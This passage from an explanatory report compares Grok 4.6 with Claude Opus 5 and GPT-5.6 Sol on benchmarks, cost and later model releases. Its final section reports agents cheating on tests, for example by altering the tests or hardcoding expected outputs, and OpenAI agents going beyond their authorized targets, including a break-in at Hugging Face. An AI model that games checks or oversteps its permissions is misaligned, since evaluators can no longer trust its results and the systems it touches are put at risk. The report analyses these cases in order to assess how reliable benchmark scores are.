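| Claude Opus 5, high | 48 | $3.61 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 50 | $4.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 |

Only Grok's low setting is on the list, and few buyers would choose it when Sol at medium scores four points higher for two cents more. Grok's high setting is not on the list because Sol at extra high has the same score, costs less and takes about half as long. The scores are rounded, so Grok at high could be ahead of Sol at extra high by a fraction of a point.

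### How much is one more point worth?

Suppose that each point on the index is worth v dollars per task to a buyer:

net value = v × index score − cost per task

With the scores and costs from launch, the best model changes as v rises:

| Value of one point | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.20 | $11.36 | $10.57 | $11.16 | Grok 4.6 |
| $1.00 | $60.16 | $60.97 | $59.96 | Claude Opus 5 |

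Opus 5 cost $1.19 more than Grok and scored two points higher, which justifies the extra cost only if a point is worth more than about $0.60. Because the scores are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from about $0.40 to $1.19.

If one more index point means that the model completes about one more task in every hundred, then v is one-hundredth of the cost of a failure. A break-even value of $0.60 corresponds to a failure that costs $60 to fix, perhaps an hour of a professional's time. This translation is rough, because a fifth of the August index comes from an Elo score, but it suggests that Grok was the better choice for a first draft, and Opus 5 for work where an error takes a skilled person hours to find.

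The extra cost per point from Opus 5 barely changed on later versions of the index. It was $0.57 on version 4.3 and $0.55 on version 5, for which Artificial Analysis ran Grok at extra high. Sol affected the choice more, because at its reduced price, Sol at extra high beats Grok at high on version 4.3 for any positive v, unless Grok has a lead too small to show in the rounded figures.

For programming, the answer depends on the version of CursorBench. On version 3.2, Grok at extra high beats every setting of Opus 5 and Sol if a point is worth more than about 10 cents. Its main competitor on price is GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, which scored 61.1% at max for $0.39 per task. Grok scored 9.7 points more for an extra $2.42 per task, so it is the better choice if a failed task costs more than about $25 to fix, which is usually the case when a programmer reviews the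 work.

On version 4.0, Grok at extra high doesn't come first, however much a buyer values a point. Opus 5 at low effort scored 0.7 points less but cost $1.23 less, so it is the better choice for a buyer who values a point at less than $1.76. Opus 5 at medium effort scored 1.9 points more for an extra $0.84, so it is better for a buyer who values a point at more than $0.44. These ranges overlap, so they cover every buyer. But the gaps in score are small enough to be due to chance, and a different set of tasks could put Grok ahead for some buyers.

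## Which models led the field by October 2026?

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, led the Intelligence Index for most of October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis. By then SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a successor to the model named in the supposed claim. Even if Grok 4.6 had been better than GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, it would not have been the best model available in October.

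### The September releases

Each row compares a new model with an older one from the same company on the same test:

| Older model | Newer model | Release of newer model | Test | Older score | Newer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | About September 3 | Intelligence Index 4.3 | 47 | 53 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | September 21 | CursorBench 4.0 | 41.4% | 46.3% |
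| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Intelligence Index 4.3 | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | Intelligence Index 4.3 | 47 | 52 |

The scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol come from version 4.3.2, a minor update, so those two gains are slightly less certain.

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after Grok 4.6, at the same token prices. Musk had said it would have 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, which would make it about 40% larger than Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 improved most on long jobs, where Grok 4.6 was weakest. It scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from Grok 4.6's 20.3%, and gained 111 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, enough to win roughly 65% of comparisons with Grok 4.6.

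SpaceXAI's launch table slightly overstates these gains because it mostly compares Grok 4.7 at extra high effort with Grok 4.6 at high. On CursorBench 4.0, the difference in effort accounts for one point of the reported 5.9-point gain. The table above uses extra high for both.

Grok 4.7's results also count against the claim about Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 is a larger model and was trained for longer, but it only roughly matched Opus 5 on CursorBench 4.0, a test from SpaceXAI's own subsidiary, scoring 46.3% to Opus 5's 46.6%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 at 49.0%, 11 points above SpaceXAI's figure for Grok 4.7. The exact gap is uncertain because the two companies' results for the same model can differ by about 6 points. But if Grok 4.7 was no better than Opus 5 on long programming jobs, Grok 4.6 was almost certainly worse than Opus 5 on them.

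GPT-6 Astra looked like a modest improvement at first. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the August version of the index, although OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token and each task cost 75% more. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on AA-Briefcase but lost about as many on GDPval-AA v2. It improved most clearly at admitting when it didn't know an answer, with a hallucination rate of 51% at max effort, compared with 92% for Sol.

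Astra moved ahead of Sol when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests. It also leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate composite score from Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol.

For a buyer considering Grok 4.6 on price, GPT-6.1 Sol mattered more than Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that it cost $0.72 per task at max effort, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 at high effort cost $1.86 per task on this generation of the index and scored 44. By October, OpenAI was selling a model that scored 8 points higher for less than 40% of the cost. Musk's August case for Grok 4.6 rested largely on value, and it no longer held for general work.

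Opus 5.5 also costs 20% less than Opus 5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the price of reading cached input fell from $0.50 to $0.20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a "major step up from Opus 5" that performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. In one example, Anthropic asked both Opus models to shorten the load time of every page in a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved.

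Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows no saving at max effort. It lists a cost of $5.98 per task, compared with $5.86 for Opus 5. Every type of token got cheaper, so Opus 5.5 must have used more tokens. The 40% saving presumably applies to lower effort settings, which most customers use.

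### Why October's scores can't be compared with August's

GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 61 on the Intelligence Index on September 3, 53 on version 4.3 later that month, and 57 on version 5 in October. The scores differ because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Comparing Grok 4.6's 61 from August with Opus 5.5's 58 from October would therefore wrongly suggest that Grok was ahead.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on October 27. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and none of the nine tests from August remains in its original form:

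| Test in version 5 | What the model has to do | Weight | Best model on October 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across business applications | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code that a maintainer would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
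| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete long technical jobs | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts and avoid false answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

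The physics test shows how a score can fall while a model stays the same. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the 40 that remained. If it would also have solved the 30 easier ones, its score on the full set would be

(30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 ≈ 78%

Dropping easy questions lowers every model's score but spreads the leading models further apart, which makes the index better at ranking them. Private test data, which is harder for companies to train for, grew from 20% of the index in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.

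Opus 5.5 led version 5 with a score of 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Artificial Analysis had probably tested Grok 4.7 by then, and if so, the model scored no higher than 50. No Grok model led any of the nine tests.

### How the three older models ranked on newer tests

Artificial Analysis kept scoring the older models as it changed its index. On version 4.3, Opus 5 scored 51, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and Grok 4.6 scored 44, with Grok at high effort and the others at max. Grok trailed both by more than it had in August, when it tied with Sol and was two points behind Opus 5. Opus 5 was also ahead of Grok 4.6 on version 5.

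Grok's decline doesn't seem to come from Artificial Analysis giving less weight to office work. Agent tests of that kind made up 34% of the total in August, when there were two, and 30% in version 4.3, which had three. Grok also did well on the new tests. It beat Sol on AA-Briefcase, and on AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 tasks from the software company Zapier, it scored 66.7%, apparently second only to Astra's 68.5%.

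The move to Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a better explanation. Grok 4.6 had scored about as well as the leaders on the easier version 2.1, but on version 4.0 SpaceXAI reported 20.3% for Grok, while Artificial Analysis measured Sol at 39.9%. The test makes up 10% of the index, so that difference accounts for about 2 points of Sol's 3-point lead. The same test accounts for almost 3 of the 7 points between Grok and Opus 5. The calculation is approximate because the scores come from two different testers, but it is consistent with Grok's weakness on other long technical tasks.

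AutomationBench-AA is still a good result for Grok, but the main score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of workflows that a model completes in full without breaking a rule, which was 41.6% for Astra, 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5. Grok isn't among the models listed. Grok 4.6 probably got more of each job right on average than Opus 5 but left more jobs partly done, which matters to a company that wants to automate a process without a person checking it.

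Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was first on the index by December. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second on November 17, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, and Opus 5.5, which scored 59. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the next day, took third place. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

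### What Musk said about Grok's position

In August, Cognition, the maker of FrontierCode, posted that Grok 4.6 had surpassed GPT-5.6 Sol but was still slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. This supports only the part of Musk's October claim about GPT-5.6. According to The Standard, Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models. As reported there, his reply did not dispute Cognition's ranking of Grok 4.6. That doesn't mean he agreed with it, but he would have had an obvious reason to object if he believed Grok 4.6 was better than Opus 5.

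Musk's forecast for Grok 4.7 was wrong, judging by SpaceXAI's own launch table. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests but lost to Fable 5.1 on four, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it trailed by 20 points. The table left out GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, though other charts in the announcement included Astra on three tests and Opus 5 on CursorBench 4.0. SpaceXAI called Grok 4.7 only "highly competitive in its class". Musk had acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release something better, and it did the next day.

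Musk reportedly ranked Grok behind Anthropic's strongest model in a September interview with China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster. He had already conceded in July that Anthropic was the leader. The interview doesn't settle how Grok 4.6 compares with Opus 5, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and that model was well ahead of Opus 5 on the August version of the index. Musk could have believed that Grok was behind Fable 5.1 but ahead of Opus 5, though the test results give little support to the latter.

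On October 7 Musk said that SpaceX's Grok Bot would use the best model for each task, including Opus 5.5. SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.7 to work natively in Grok Bot's harness, so Grok had an advantage there. Musk still wanted Opus 5.5 for some tasks, so he presumably thought it was better at them than any Grok model.

The plan is weaker evidence about the older models. Opus 5.5 is a clear improvement on Opus 5, so Musk could want to use it even if he never thought Opus 5 was better than Grok 4.6. Grok could also be the best or cheapest choice for some work even if other work goes to Claude. But the announcement is hard to reconcile with a belief that Grok was the best model at everything in October.

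Musk had promoted Grok 4.7's first place on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index three days earlier. The index, launched on September 28, combines three benchmarks that measure how well agents find and fix security flaws. The two October statements don't contradict each other, because Grok 4.7 could lead on those benchmarks while Opus 5.5 led on most other work.

### Did Grok cheat on its tests?

A high score is only useful if the model didn't cheat to get it. In early December the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

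Cheating can raise a benchmark score when the grader checks the result but not how the agent got it. For example, an agent that can't fix a bug might change the test that detects it, or write a program that returns the expected answer only for the tested inputs. A grader that only checks whether the tests pass would count both as successes.

Suppose that a model honestly solves a share s of the tasks. On each of the others it cheats with probability c, and the grader misses the cheating with probability m. The measured score is then

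s + (1 − s) × c × m

With s at 40%, c at 50% and m at 20%, the model scores 46%. An equally capable model that cheats only 1% of the time scores 40.1%. These numbers are made up, but a difference of about 6 points is larger than most gaps between leading models on the index. If the grader catches all cheating, m is zero and the advantage disappears.

Gray Swan's rates can't be subtracted from Grok 4.7's scores. Tests of this kind usually use scenarios in which cheating is tempting, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. Benchmarks also differ in how easy they are to cheat on. Still, a buyer should be more careful with Grok 4.7's results than with GPT-6.2 Astra's, especially on tests that only check whether the final output passes.

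Grok 4.6's cheating rate can't be inferred from Grok 4.7's, because Grok 4.7 has a different base model, a longer run of reinforcement learning and what SpaceXAI calls an entirely new set of safeguards. Any of these could have made cheating more or less common. Rates also vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

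OpenAI found a similar contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The company then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and that Astra never did. Sol's results may need the same caution as Grok's, although going beyond an authorized target isn't quite the same as cheating on a task.

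AutomationBench-AA provides limited evidence about Grok 4.6 itself. Its tasks include guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Breaking one reduces the task's score to zero. Since no task can score more than 100%, Grok 4.6's average of 66.7% means it broke a guardrail in at most a third of the tasks. The true share could be far lower, because unfinished work also loses points. But an agent can respect every guardrail on this test and still cheat on a coding task, so the result doesn't show how often Grok 4.6 would cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios.
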